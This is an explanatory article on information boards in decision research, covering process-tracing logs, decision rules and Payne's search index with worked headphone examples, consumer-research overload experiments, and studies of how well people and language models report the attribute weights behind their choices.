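# Information boards and the study of which product attributes people and AI models inspect before buying

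## What an information board is and what it records

An information board is a table of competing products in which every fact stays covered until the person choosing asks to see it. Psychologists and consumer researchers have used these boards since the 1970s to find out what people look at before they buy, and a researcher can give the same table to an AI model. The method is a form of process tracing, which records what a decision-maker does before choosing as well as the choice itself. *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) defines the resulting data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations".

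An example board has three headphones and four facts about each. The buyer sees the row and column labels and twelve closed cells. An imagined buyer opens the prices of headphones A, B and C in that order, then the battery life of B and of C, and buys C. Here is the whole board, with the five openings numbered in brackets. The buyer never sees the values that have no bracketed number.

| | Price | Battery life | Weight | Noise reduction |
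|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphone A | $149 (1) | 30 hours | 250 g | 25 dB |
| Headphone B | $79 (2) | 20 hours (4) | 290 g | 18 dB |
| Headphone C | $99 (3) | 45 hours (5) | 210 g | 30 dB |

A shop that recorded only the sale would know that the buyer chose C. That rules out a buyer who only wanted the cheapest pair, but not much else. C has the longest battery life, the lowest weight and the strongest noise reduction, so the buyer may have cared about any one of these or weighed all four columns against each other. The five openings narrow this down considerably, because none was in the last two columns. Neither C's 210 grams nor its 30 decibels can have influenced the choice, unless the buyer already knew the product. The buyer also opened A's price and nothing else about A, but the record doesn't show why. The $149 price may have been over the buyer's budget, or the buyer may have meant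 to come back to A and never did.

Each headphone on this board is an alternative, or option. Price, battery life, weight and noise reduction are attributes, the properties on which the alternatives differ. A cell holds the value of one attribute for one alternative, and opening a cell is a lookup. Every lookup takes at least a little time and effort, and some experimenters also charge points or money for it. The search order is the sequence of lookups, and the stopping point is when the buyer stops looking and chooses, which here happens after five of the twelve cells.

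The order in which a buyer opens cells matters separately from which cells they open. Another buyer could open the same five cells but read both facts about B before turning to C. Researchers summarize such differences with a search index, a number computed from successive lookups.

### The raw data

A board yields five kinds of raw data:

- which cells the buyer opened, and so which ones the buyer left closed
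- how often the buyer opened each cell
- in what order
- for how long each cell stayed open
- which alternative the buyer chose

On a computer, all of this comes from a simple log. Each line lists a cell's name and the times it opened and closed, and the last line records the choice. If A's price opens 0.8 seconds after the board appears and closes at 2.1 seconds, the buyer had 1.3 seconds to read it.

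All other measures are calculated from the entries in the board's log. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) derived eight measures from the log of Mouselab, which became the standard computer version of the board. These included the total number of openings, the total time spent in open boxes, the average time per opening and the share of time spent on the most important attribute.

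The meaning of the counts depends on whether a cell stays open after the buyer has read it. In Mouselab, a box closes as soon as the pointer leaves it, so a buyer who forgets a price has to open the box again, and the log shows two lookups. Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, built a board of four mobile phones on which a clicked cell stayed open until the choice. On such a board, nobody needs a second lookup, and the researcher can't tell how long a person spent on any one cell because several values are in view together. Both designs record which cells a person opened and the order in which they first opened them, but their data on rereading and time are not comparable.

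Durations need some caution even in Mouselab. A box may stay open for four seconds because the buyer is thinking hard about the number in it, or because the pointer happened to rest there.

### Why choices alone were not enough

The older way to study choice was to compare the options people were offered with the ones they chose, usually with a regression that gives each attribute a weight. Researchers took a large weight as a sign that the attribute mattered to the buyer. Reisen and his co-authors recount the objections to this practice, including psychologist Ola Svenson's 1979 remark that "human decision making cannot be understood simply by studying final decisions".

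Different mental steps can lead to the same purchase. One buyer might score all three headphones on all four attributes and choose the highest total, while another reads only the weight column and chooses the lightest pair. Both could buy C, though the second buyer ignored nine of the twelve cells. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data*, make the same point about gambles, where one choice can agree with several theories.

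Lookups can also be used to test a model of how people make decisions. In the priority heuristic, a model of how people choose between gambles, a person compares the smallest payoffs first and considers other facts only if those payoffs are too similar to decide the choice. People who follow it should open the smallest payoffs more often than the largest ones and keep them open longer. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested these predictions in 2008 and found that the lookups mostly contradicted the model.

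Choices alone are sometimes enough. An experimenter can tell two theories apart by offering options on which they predict different choices, and a shop that only wants to forecast sales may need just a model that predicts choices. Recording lookups is worth the effort when the question is about the steps that lead to a choice.

Deadlines, which prompted the 1986 study, are a good example. A person with fifteen seconds to choose might read the same facts faster, read only the most important ones, or switch to a simpler rule. Payne and colleagues noted that almost all earlier studies of time pressure had looked only at the information people were given and the choices they made, which is generally not enough to show that their rule changed. The three reactions look different in a log of lookups. Faster reading shortens each opening, selective reading increases the share of time spent on the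 most important attribute, and a new rule often changes the order of search.

### From envelopes to function calls

The idea of observing the steps in a decision came from research on problem solving. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while they worked on tasks such as logic or chess, and analysed the solution as a chain of small operations. In 1976 John Payne, a decision researcher later at Duke University, applied this approach to choice by combining an information board with thinking aloud. Ten years later, Payne and colleagues still analysed choice this way. They broke every decision rule into elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted them to measure how much effort the rule takes. An information board records only the reading, not the comparing, adding or rejecting. As Reisen and colleagues stress, a log of lookups therefore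 contains no direct data on how a person combined the facts.

In consumer research, Berning and Jacoby (1974), in *Patterns of Information Acquisition in New Product Purchases*, used what they called a process methodology to compare how much information buyers requested from different sources. By 1982 the technique was common enough that Dubois, in *Information display boards (IDB)*, could analyse about 500 board experiments from a single research programme.

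The first information boards were physical. In one version, cards with product facts sat in envelopes on a panel, and the researcher recorded the order in which a person opened the envelopes and how many times they opened each one (Yıldırım and Taşabat, 2019, *Dynamic MouselabWEB*). In another, the participant told the experimenter which cell to reveal, and the experimenter noted the request, uncovered the cell and covered it again (Lindell, House and colleagues, 2018, *A tutorial on DynaSearch*). Both methods made lookups slow and rather public, and a researcher taking notes by hand could not time them to a fraction of a second.

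Mouselab moved the board onto an IBM personal computer in the mid-1980s. A box opened when the participant moved the pointer into it and closed when the pointer left. The program logged the order of openings, the time each box stayed open, the choice and the total time, with response times accurate to a sixtieth of a second. Payne and colleagues calculated that a person could move between boxes in less than a tenth of a second, and concluded that the pace of search depended mainly on deciding where to point. Opening a box took much less time and effort than asking an experimenter for a card, which may itself change how much people look up.

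A browser version, MouselabWEB, followed. According to MouselabWEB's *Research Applications*, experimenters have used it in the laboratory and over the internet since the summer of 2004. The mechanism stayed much the same. A transparent image lies over each box, and when the mouse crosses it, a script hides the grey cover, shows the value and records when the box opens and closes.

A language model can use function calls instead of a mouse. The model writes a request for, say, the battery life of headphone B, and a program returns the value and logs the request. The first three kinds of raw data and the choice can be recorded as before, but the time between requests can't be interpreted the same way because it depends on the computer and on how much text the model writes in between. The returned value also normally stays in the text that the model works from, so this board is more like the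 phone board, with its permanently open cells, than like Mouselab.

### What was inspected, what had influence, and what the buyer says mattered

Suppose someone now asks the headphone buyer why they chose that pair, and the buyer answers, "long battery life, and they're light". The log shows that the buyer inspected battery life, but not whether it influenced the choice. The log is evidence against weight having been a reason, because the buyer never opened a weight cell.

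A covered value can normally influence a choice only if the buyer opens its cell. The exception is a buyer who already knows the value or can guess it from the product's name, so Reisen and colleagues, who used real phones, removed the brand and model names. A buyer may also open a cell without being influenced by its value. The headphone buyer, for example, may have settled on C after seeing its price and opened the two battery cells for reassurance. Researchers can test this by running the board again with C's battery life cut to 15 hours and seeing whether the buyer still takes C. They can also collect many choices and estimate how strongly each attribute affects them.

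Buyers can also be influenced by features outside the cells, such as a brand name in a row label or a product's place at the top of the table, which are visible before the first lookup. These features are surface cues, meaning they are easily seen and can sway a choice without giving the value the buyer asked about. A surface cue may decide the purchase without appearing in the log.

People's reports of how they chose are a third kind of evidence, and they are more accurate than many psychologists assumed. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films, with nine attributes for each option, and then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Stated and estimated weights correlated at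 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easy to achieve, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

In a study by Reisen and colleagues, each student made 30 choices among phones, then worked out with the experimenter a rule exact enough for a computer to follow. One student's rule was to count the features on a list. Another kept only the phones with text messaging and a vibration alert, then took the cheapest. The rules predicted the student's actual choice in 73 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, while random guessing among four phones would be right 25 percent of the time. But a rule can reproduce the choices without describing how the student made them, and the first experiment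 paid students a franc for every correct prediction, which rewarded such a rule as much as an accurate description.

Language models can also report on themselves, with mixed accuracy. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using particular attribute weights, then asked them to state those weights. The stated weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. When asked about the same decisions, the same models without that training gave weights that were almost unrelated to the trained ones, so the trained models were not just guessing what a sensible chooser would value.

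Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, looked at preferences that nobody had trained in on purpose. Four small language models, each in two settings, chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages that rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. From a first batch of choices the researchers fitted the equation

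logit(*p*) = β₀ + Σ β*ₐ* *dₐ*

where *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, *dₐ* is its lead or deficit on attribute *a*, and β*ₐ* is the pull of that attribute. The attribute whose product β*ₐdₐ* pushed hardest towards the predicted option counted as the driver of the choice. On new problems the equation predicted 80.4 percent of the choices, while the attribute that the model named matched the driver 61.0 percent of the time.

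The second figure probably makes the reports look worse than they were. Where the equation predicted the wrong option, the driver is an attribute that favours the option the model rejected, so a model explaining its choice sensibly would hardly name it. If there were no matches on those problems, agreement on the rest would be about 76 percent. The average also combines rates ranging from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano choosing software to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini, with more reasoning, choosing policies. All four attributes were in the prompt from the start, so the experiment compares the attributes that influenced the models' choices with the ones they reported, but doesn't record which ones they inspected. To record that, the researchers would have had to hide the values and make the models ask for them.

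## Decision rules and the search patterns they predict

A log of lookups is hard to interpret without an expected pattern to compare it with. Researchers derive expected patterns from decision rules, which are step-by-step procedures for using product facts to make a choice. Each rule determines which cells a buyer needs, in what order, and when the buyer can stop looking, so it predicts the search as well as the purchase.

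A choice among three pairs of headphones shows how the main rules differ. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a high score for price means a low price. The weights show how much the buyer cares about each attribute. The buyer knows these weights from the start, so only the twelve scores are hidden.

| | Battery life (weight 4) | Sound (weight 3) | Price (weight 2) | Comfort (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
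| Headphone A | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Headphone B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Headphone C | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

### Five rules and three different purchases

Under weighted adding, the buyer multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for one headphone before moving to the next. The totals are 4×5 + 3×2 + 2×2 + 1×2 = 32 for A, 39 for B and 38 for C, so the buyer chooses B. The buyer inspects all twelve cells, row by row. Weighted adding is a compensatory rule because a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. C has the worst battery, but its sound and comfort bring it within one point of B.

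Equal weighting works the same way without the weights. The totals are 11, 15 and 16, so the buyer takes C. C wins because comfort, which this buyer hardly cares about, now counts as much as battery life. The rule is still compensatory. The buyer still needs all twelve cells and would still naturally go row by row, so an observer can't tell from the search that the buyer ignored the weights.

Lexicographic choice is much quicker. The buyer opens the column for battery, the most important attribute, finds scores of 5, 4 and 3, and takes A after three lookups. The buyer would go on to sound, the next most important attribute, and then to price and comfort, only to break a tie. The rule is noncompensatory, because A's poor scores on other attributes can't count against it. Psychologists call the two-option form take-the-best. A person using it checks clues in order of how reliably they point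 to the better option, and stops at the first clue that separates the pair. If battery life is the most reliable clue, the person chooses A over B after two lookups.

Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, also begins with the most important attribute. The buyer compares each product's score with a cutoff and drops every product that falls short, then does the same with the next attribute until one product is left. If the cutoff is 4 for every attribute, the buyer opens the three battery cells and drops C, then opens the sound cells of A and B and drops A. That leaves B after five lookups. Because the rule is noncompensatory, the buyer rejects C without seeing that it has the best sound of the three.

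A small change in the cutoff can make a large difference. With a cutoff of 3, all three headphones pass on battery life, A fails on sound, and B and C pass everything. The buyer has then opened ten cells and still has to pick between B and C at random.

Satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1955, means taking the first product that is good enough on every attribute. With a cutoff of 3, the buyer opens A's battery life and sound, and rejects A for its sound. All four of B's scores pass, so the buyer takes B after six lookups without opening anything about C. This is another noncompensatory rule, since one failing score is enough to reject a product. If no product passes, the version that Payne and colleagues programmed picks one at random.

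The order of products on the page is a surface cue, but here it decides what a satisficing buyer purchases, even though the buyer checks every attribute of the product they choose. If C had been at the top, its scores of 3, 5, 3 and 5 would have passed and the search would have ended after four lookups.

### Counting the effort

The five searches involve very different amounts of work. The elementary operations that Payne and colleagues counted, which they called elementary information processes, come in eight kinds: reading a value, comparing two alternatives, finding the size of a difference, adding, multiplying, eliminating an alternative, moving to the next item and announcing the choice. A simplified count for the headphones looks like this:

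| Rule | Read | Multiply | Add | Compare | Eliminate | Choose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 12 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 36 |
| Equal weighting | 12 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Lexicographic choice | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Elimination, cutoff 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Satisficing, cutoff 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 14 |

The table leaves out moves between cells and the work of deciding which attribute matters most, and it treats a check against a cutoff as a comparison.

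The larger the board, the more operations lexicographic choice saves compared with weighted adding. In computer simulations by Payne and colleagues, with two alternatives and two attributes, weighted adding took an average of 28 operations and lexicographic choice took about 21. With eight of each, the averages were 400 and about 173. The researchers treated every operation as equally effortful, which they called an oversimplification. Multiplying 4 by 5 probably takes longer than noticing that 5 is more than 4, so the totals probably understate the effort of weighted adding.

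### Trading effort against accuracy

According to the effort-accuracy account, people weigh the work a rule takes against its chances of finding a good option, and they change rules when the situation changes. To test whether shortcuts could be worth it, Payne and colleagues needed a measure of accuracy. They used the weighted total of the chosen option as its value and calculated

relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) / (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)

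A random pick among the headphones is worth 36.3 points on average, and the best choice is B with 39. Equal weighting leads to C, which has a relative accuracy of about 0.6. Lexicographic choice leads to A, which has a relative accuracy of about −1.6, much worse than a random pick.

Shortcuts usually do better than that. The researchers ran ten rules on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions, with two, five or eight alternatives and two, five or eight attributes. When the weights were fairly similar and there was no time limit, equal weighting scored 0.89 with 85 operations, while weighted adding needed 160. Lexicographic choice scored 0.69 with 60. When the weights were very uneven, equal weighting fell to 0.67 and lexicographic choice rose to 0.90, because someone who looks only at the most important attribute loses little if the others hardly matter.

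These boards could include dominated alternatives, meaning options that another option matches or beats on every attribute. When the researchers removed them, equal weighting dropped to 0.41 with similar weights and 0.27 with uneven ones, and satisficing dropped from just over 0.3 to 0.07 or less. Lexicographic choice barely changed. A shortcut that works well on a shop's full catalogue may therefore work badly on a shortlist that already excludes the obviously poor products. None of the three headphones is dominated, which is partly why shortcuts work so badly on this board.

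The accuracy measure assumes that the weighted total reflects what the buyer wants. A person who can't stand poor sound would be right to reject A whatever its total, but the simulation would count that strictness as a source of error.

A more basic objection is that choosing a rule also takes effort. Working out how accurate each rule would be on a new board takes more work than weighted adding does. Payne and colleagues suggested that people learn from experience which rules suit which kinds of problem, but their simulation covers only the results of using a rule, not how people choose one.

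### Payne's index and the shape of the board

Testing the account on people requires a measure of how they search. The usual one is an index that John Payne introduced in 1976. It classifies each move from one opened cell to the next. A move is alternative-wise if the buyer stays with the same product and looks at another attribute, and attribute-wise if the buyer stays with the same attribute and looks at another product. If *w* is the number of alternative-wise moves and *x* the number of attribute-wise moves, then

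Payne's index = (*w* − *x*) / (*w* + *x*)

The index runs from −1 for purely attribute-wise search to +1 for purely alternative-wise search. The formula excludes diagonal moves, which change both product and attribute. In the satisficing search above, the buyer made four alternative-wise moves and one diagonal move, from A's sound to B's battery life, so the index is +1. The elimination search with a cutoff of 4 consisted of three attribute-wise moves and one diagonal move, so its index is −1.

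Payne and colleagues used the index in an experiment with 16 students, who chose from sets of four gambles with hidden payoffs and probabilities. The index averaged −0.12 when the probabilities, which served as the weights, were similar, and −0.37 when one outcome was much more likely than the rest. The effort-accuracy account predicts this shift because uneven weights make lexicographic choice more accurate and equal weighting less accurate, without changing the effort either rule requires.

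A second experiment with ten students found a similar shift, from +0.12 to −0.13. The shift is more convincing than the values. On the same kind of problem, with similar probabilities and no time limit, the first group averaged about −0.11 and the second about +0.11. Inferring a rule from the sign of the index would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about the two groups.

The shape of the board also affects the index, so a researcher could easily mistake random search for a strategy. Suppose someone opens cells on the headphone board at random. For any cell, three other cells belong to the same headphone and two to the same attribute. Alternative-wise moves therefore outnumber attribute-wise moves by three to two, and the index averages about (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = +0.2. With three headphones and nine attributes, the average is (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = +0.6. With nine headphones and three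 attributes, it is −0.6.

Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, proposed a corrected index that takes random opening as its zero point. For *m* products, *k* attributes and *N* moves of every kind, including diagonal ones, it is

corrected index = √*N* × [(*mk* / *N*)(*w* − *x*) − (*k* − *m*)] / √[*m*²(*k* − 1) + *k*²(*m* − 1)]

The term *k* − *m* removes the surplus of alternative-wise or attribute-wise moves that the board's shape would produce by chance. Dividing by the denominator expresses the remainder in standard deviations under random opening, so a score of 2 means the search was two standard deviations more alternative-wise than expected by chance.

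Take a buyer who first eliminates a headphone and then weighs up the other two. The buyer opens the battery cells of C, B and A in that order, and drops C for scoring below 4. Next the buyer opens A's sound, price and comfort, then B's comfort, price and sound, and takes B with 39 points to A's 32. These nine lookups contain eight moves, five of them alternative-wise and three attribute-wise. Payne's index is (5 − 3) / (5 + 3) = +0.25. The corrected index is

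√8 × [(12 / 8) × 2 − 1] / √59 = 0.74

A score of +0.25 could easily have come from random clicking, because the corrected score is less than one standard deviation above chance. Without the correction, it would suggest a mild preference for reading one product at a time.

But this buyer searched in two orderly stages, not at random. Payne's index is −1 for the first two moves and +0.67 for the other six. Both indices hide these stages by averaging over them. Payne and colleagues included this two-stage rule in their simulations because earlier studies had found people using it. It therefore makes sense to split a log into parts before calculating anything.

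Yıldırım and Taşabat give the range of the corrected index as −1 to +1, but it has no such limits, and the satisficing search above scores 2.5. The score also depends on the length of the search. A buyer who makes twice as many moves in the same proportions scores 1.4 times as far from zero, which makes it hard to compare thorough buyers with hasty ones.

Payne and Bettman (1994) responded to the proposal in *The costs and benefits of alternative measures of search behavior*. According to Riedl and Brandstätter (2006), in *Measures for Quantitative Process-Tracing Methods*, they showed that the corrected index has weaknesses on square boards, which have as many products as attributes. Riedl and Brandstätter recommend Payne's index for square boards, where opening cells at random already gives an average score of zero, and the corrected index for all others.

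### Direction is not the same as compensation

Yıldırım and Taşabat note that researchers often take a positive index as a sign of compensatory rules and a negative one as a sign of noncompensatory rules. Satisficing is a counterexample because it produces alternative-wise search but doesn't allow trade-offs.

The additive difference rule is a counterexample in the other direction. A buyer using it compares two products attribute by attribute, adds up the differences, and then compares the winner with the next product. A leads B by 1 on battery life but trails by 2, 2 and 1 on the other attributes, so B wins by 4. B then loses to C by 1, so the buyer chooses C, as under equal weighting. Strengths can offset weaknesses in each comparison, but if the buyer reads the two products in the same order on every attribute, every move that counts in Payne's index is attribute-wise.

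### How much buyers open, and how evenly

Yıldırım and Taşabat group the measures of search into depth, content and sequence. Depth covers how many cells a buyer opens, how often the buyer returns to them and how long the search takes. Content covers which facts get attention, and sequence is what the two indices measure. The number of cells opened per product and per attribute already separates several of the rules:

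| Rule | Cells opened for A, B, C | Cells opened for battery, sound, price, comfort | Payne's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | +1 |
| Equal weighting | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | +1 |
| Lexicographic choice | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Elimination, cutoff 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Satisficing, cutoff 3 | 2, 4, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | +1 |

(The two adding rules score +1 if the buyer starts each row at battery life.)

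Researchers often summarize the second column as the variability of search across alternatives, for example the standard deviation of the share of cells opened per product. The satisficing buyer opened half of A's cells, all of B's and none of C's, which gives 0.41. Weighted adding gives zero because every product gets the same attention. Lexicographic choice also gives zero, although it leaves three quarters of the board unopened, so only the variability across attributes distinguishes the two rules.

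How much of a board people inspect can change what the direction of their search implies about their decision rule. In *The Relationship Between Cognitive Abilities and the Decision-Making Process*, Jin, Ji and Peng (2019) had 57 younger and 64 older adults choose among options such as friends, cars or nursing homes, on boards with five alternatives and five attributes. In decisions relevant to their own lives, Payne's index averaged +0.37 for the younger group and +0.52 for the older group. The boards were square, so their shape can't explain these positive values, but the values alone don't show that people were adding up scores.

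However, either adding rule requires opening all 25 cells, and the younger group opened only 11.8 on average and the older group 15.4. Satisficing fits these averages better, as does reading two or three favourites thoroughly. The number of cells opened varied widely within both groups, so the averages may also mix different kinds of people.

### Working back from a trace to a rule

Researchers can rarely identify a decision rule from one measure, so they combine several. Riedl and Brandstätter described 14 rules and proposed applying four measures one after another to narrow down which of them fits.

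Their first measure separates out the rules that require reading every product in full. On a board with *m* products and *k* attributes, a buyer following one of these rules makes *m*(*k* − 1) moves within products and *m* − 1 moves between them. For the headphones, that is 9 moves within products and 2 between them, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is the same whether the buyer starts each new row at battery life or at the cell next to the last one opened, but Payne's index would be +1 in the first case and (9 − 2) / (9 + 2) = +0.64 in the second.

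Real people rarely match such a ratio exactly, so anyone using it has to allow some tolerance. The satisficing buyer made four moves within products and one between them, a ratio of 4. With a tolerance of 15 percent, this buyer would be mistaken for someone who added up all the scores. Counting opened cells avoids the mistake, because the satisficing buyer opened six and an adding rule needs twelve.

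The second measure is the time spent on each product. Someone who reads every product once should divide their time about equally. Under the additive difference rule, a buyer who compares A with B and then B with C has to read B twice, so the times should be in the ratio 1:2:1. This works only if cells close again after reading, as they do in Mouselab.

The third measure detects elimination and lexicographic choice. Riedl and Brandstätter give the example of a buyer who opens four cells on the first attribute, three on the second and two on the third. The average positions of these lookups in the sequence are 2.5, 6 and 8.5 for the three attributes, and their correlation with the number of cells opened is −0.995. Under rules that need every cell, the number of cells opened does not decline from one attribute to the next.

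The last measure is the final choice. If people rank all the products and state how much weight they give each attribute, the researcher can check which rule best matches their ranking. Even with all four measures, Riedl and Brandstätter could not distinguish lexicographic choice from elimination by aspects, or satisficing from a rule under which the buyer takes the first product that is good enough on any one attribute. They also could not distinguish the rules in two other pairs, and they had not yet tried the measures on real data.

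Researchers can also analyze runs of several moves, which C. Ball compared with single moves in 1997. On the headphone board, the two adding rules predict three unbroken runs of three alternative-wise moves each. The satisficing buyer makes a run of one move, which ends when A fails, and then a run of three. Payne's index is +1 in all these cases.

### When people don't search in the expected order

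All these methods assume that people read facts in the order they use them. Riedl and Brandstätter acknowledge that a person could read the board attribute by attribute, remember all the values and then do weighted adding. They consider this unlikely because human short-term memory is limited. This argument is weaker for small boards, and it doesn't apply to boards where opened cells stay visible or to a language model that still has every returned value in its text.

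*Influence of the Manner of Information Presentation on Risky Choice* (Liu, Wei and Li, 2021) shows that the order in which people read information can be only loosely linked to what they choose. In the experiment, 45 students chose between gambles in 60 pairs, where each gamble had one payoff and one probability. In one task, a key press revealed a whole gamble, and in the other it revealed both payoffs or both probabilities. The students made the same choice in both tasks 78 percent of the time. Seeing whole gambles raised the odds of choosing the one with the higher expected value (payoff times probability) by about a third.

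The researchers also tested whether each student's choices fitted better with taking the higher expected value or taking the larger payoff. Theorists usually associate the expected value rule with alternative-wise search. It was the better fit for 96 percent of students who saw whole gambles and 87 percent of those who saw one attribute at a time, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only four numbers to remember, the students could apparently combine them in either order. This would probably be harder with a large product table.

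*A new task format for investigating information search and organization* offers a way to study search and organization separately. Its board has 16 hidden facts about four market segments, randomly arranged, and the researchers record the order in which people open the facts and how they organize them. The researchers measure organization on the same scale as Payne's index, so they can see whether someone who reads by attribute also arranges the facts by attribute.

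### Different rules, identical logs

A buyer who follows one rule perfectly may leave a log that also fits another rule. Suppose a buyer inspects the battery cells of A, B and C, then buys A. Both lexicographic choice and elimination by aspects with a battery cutoff of 5 predict this log.

The five-lookup search that ended with B is just as ambiguous. It fits elimination with a cutoff of 4, but it also fits a version of lexicographic choice in which the buyer treats scores within one point of the best as tied. Under the lexicographic rule, A and B tie on battery life, C is ruled out, and B wins on sound. Buyers following either rule open the same cells in the same order and buy the same headphone.

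A compensatory and a noncompensatory rule can also produce the same search pattern and the same choice. A satisficing buyer might require at least 4 for comfort, the last attribute they check, and at least 2 for everything else. A and B pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, and C passes all four. The buyer opens all twelve cells row by row and buys C, as someone using equal weighting would.

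Choices help when two rules share a search pattern but favour different products. Weighted adding and equal weighting both require the whole board, and here they lead to B and C. A single purchase could be a slip, so researchers collect many choices and calculate how probable they are under each rule. For a choice between two options, Liu and colleagues used the equation

*P*(B) = e^(φ*V*(B)) / [e^(φ*V*(B)) + e^(φ*V*(C))]

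where *V* is the value that the rule gives an option and φ is how consistently the person follows those values. With φ set to 1, the probability of choosing B over C is 73 percent under weighted adding (39 against 38) and 27 percent under equal weighting (15 against 16). The researcher takes the logarithm of the probability of each actual choice, adds these up and multiplies the sum by −2. The rule with the lowest result fits best.

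Choices alone can't distinguish between rules that predict the same choices. Glöckner (2009), in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, therefore adds other measures, such as decision time, to estimate which rule a person used.

A researcher can also design the boards so that the rules predict different searches and choices. If A's battery score is lowered from 5 to 4, the two buyers who both chose B after five lookups no longer buy the same product. The buyer with a fixed cutoff of 4 still drops C at once and buys B. The buyer who ignores one-point differences now treats all three batteries as tied, opens C's sound cell, goes on to price and comfort, and buys C after ten lookups.

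## Experiments with card boards in consumer research

Consumer research on information boards grew out of an argument about packaging. By the early 1970s, American consumer advocates and officials were calling for more facts on packages because they believed better-informed shoppers would choose better. Granger and Billson gave this belief some support in 1972, when they found that housewives who could see the price per gram switched to cheaper packages. But Jacob Jacoby, a psychologist at Purdue University, doubted that more facts would always help, and he started a research programme to test this. Smyth (1985), in *An Exploratory Study of Consumer Psychology Using the Process Descriptive Approach*, describes most of its experiments.

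### The overload claim and its critics

Participants in Jacoby's first experiments could see all the product information. In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) gave 153 students cards for 4, 8 or 12 invented brands of laundry detergent, with 2, 4 or 6 facts on each card. The students also described their ideal detergent, and the researchers used these descriptions to judge whether each student had picked the right brand. Correct choices became more common as the total number of facts rose to 24, then less common. The researchers concluded that too much information makes choices worse, although students with more facts felt more satisfied, more certain and less confused.

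Jacoby, Speller and Berning (1974) repeated the experiment with 192 housewives, who chose among prepared dinners described by 16 to 256 facts in total. Accuracy again rose and then fell, while satisfaction kept rising.

Russo, Wilkie and Summers replied in 1974 that Jacoby's group had analysed the data incorrectly, and that a correct analysis showed better decisions with more information. 境, in *消費者の情報行動と意思決定*, a Japanese review of research on consumer decisions, objects that the more brands there are, the less likely a person is to pick the right one by luck. Jacoby's group had plotted accuracy against the total number of facts (brands multiplied by facts per brand). The table shows which sets of detergents make up each total, and how often a random choice would be correct.

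| Total facts | Brands × facts per brand | Correct by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 × 2 | 25% |
| 16 | 4 × 4 and 8 × 2 | 19% |
| 24 | 4 × 6 and 12 × 2 | 17% |
| 32 | 8 × 4 | 13% |
| 48 | 8 × 6 and 12 × 4 | 10% |
| 72 | 12 × 6 | 8% |

People who never read a card would therefore appear to suffer from overload. The problem also affects careful readers. Suppose a shopper recognizes the best brand 45 percent of the time and otherwise guesses. With four brands, the shopper is right 0.45 + 0.55/4 = 59 percent of the time. With twelve, the figure falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12 = 50 percent, although the shopper is just as good at recognizing the best brand.

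Accuracy rose between 8 and 24 facts even though the chance of a lucky pick fell, so luck can't explain the rise. The detergent experiment is therefore better evidence that some information helps than that a lot of it hurts.

The idea of overload persisted after the dispute. In *Contingent Decision Behavior*, Payne (1982) still listed poorer choices among the effects of adding facts about each option, and suggested that people may cope by reading only some of them. In *Choice or information overload?*, Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux (2016) designed an experiment to separate the burden of having many options from that of the information that comes with them.

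Another of Jacoby's experiments, on instant rice, fits Payne's suggestion about selective reading. People took longer to decide when there were more brands. But as the number of facts per brand increased, decision time rose and then fell, which Jacoby's group called "tuning out". To learn what shoppers were skipping, the researchers needed a board that recorded each lookup.

### How little people open

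In 1976 Jacoby, Chestnut, Weigl and Fisher showed 60 people a board of breakfast cereals. The names of 16 leading brands ran across the top and 35 attributes ran down the sides, which made 560 cells. Each cell was a pocket of cards printed with the same fact. The experimenters took away each card before the participant could read another, so participants had to rely on memory.

On average, people read 11.2 facts, or 2 percent of the board. They looked at about three brands and five attributes. Checking every one of those attributes for each brand would take about 16 lookups, so people probably skipped some facts even about the brands that interested them. Twelve of the 60 people read nothing and chose from the brand names alone. If the average includes those twelve, the other 48 read 14 facts on average.

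The 2 percent figure depends a lot on the size of the board. The younger adults in the experiment by Jin and colleagues opened about as many cells, but that was nearly half of their 25-cell board. People seem to want only a limited number of facts, so a bigger board mainly adds cells that they leave closed.

Half of the cereal shoppers said they wanted only a satisfactory choice, and 23 percent said they wanted the best one. That fits satisficing as a goal, but it doesn't show that shoppers followed the step-by-step satisficing rule.

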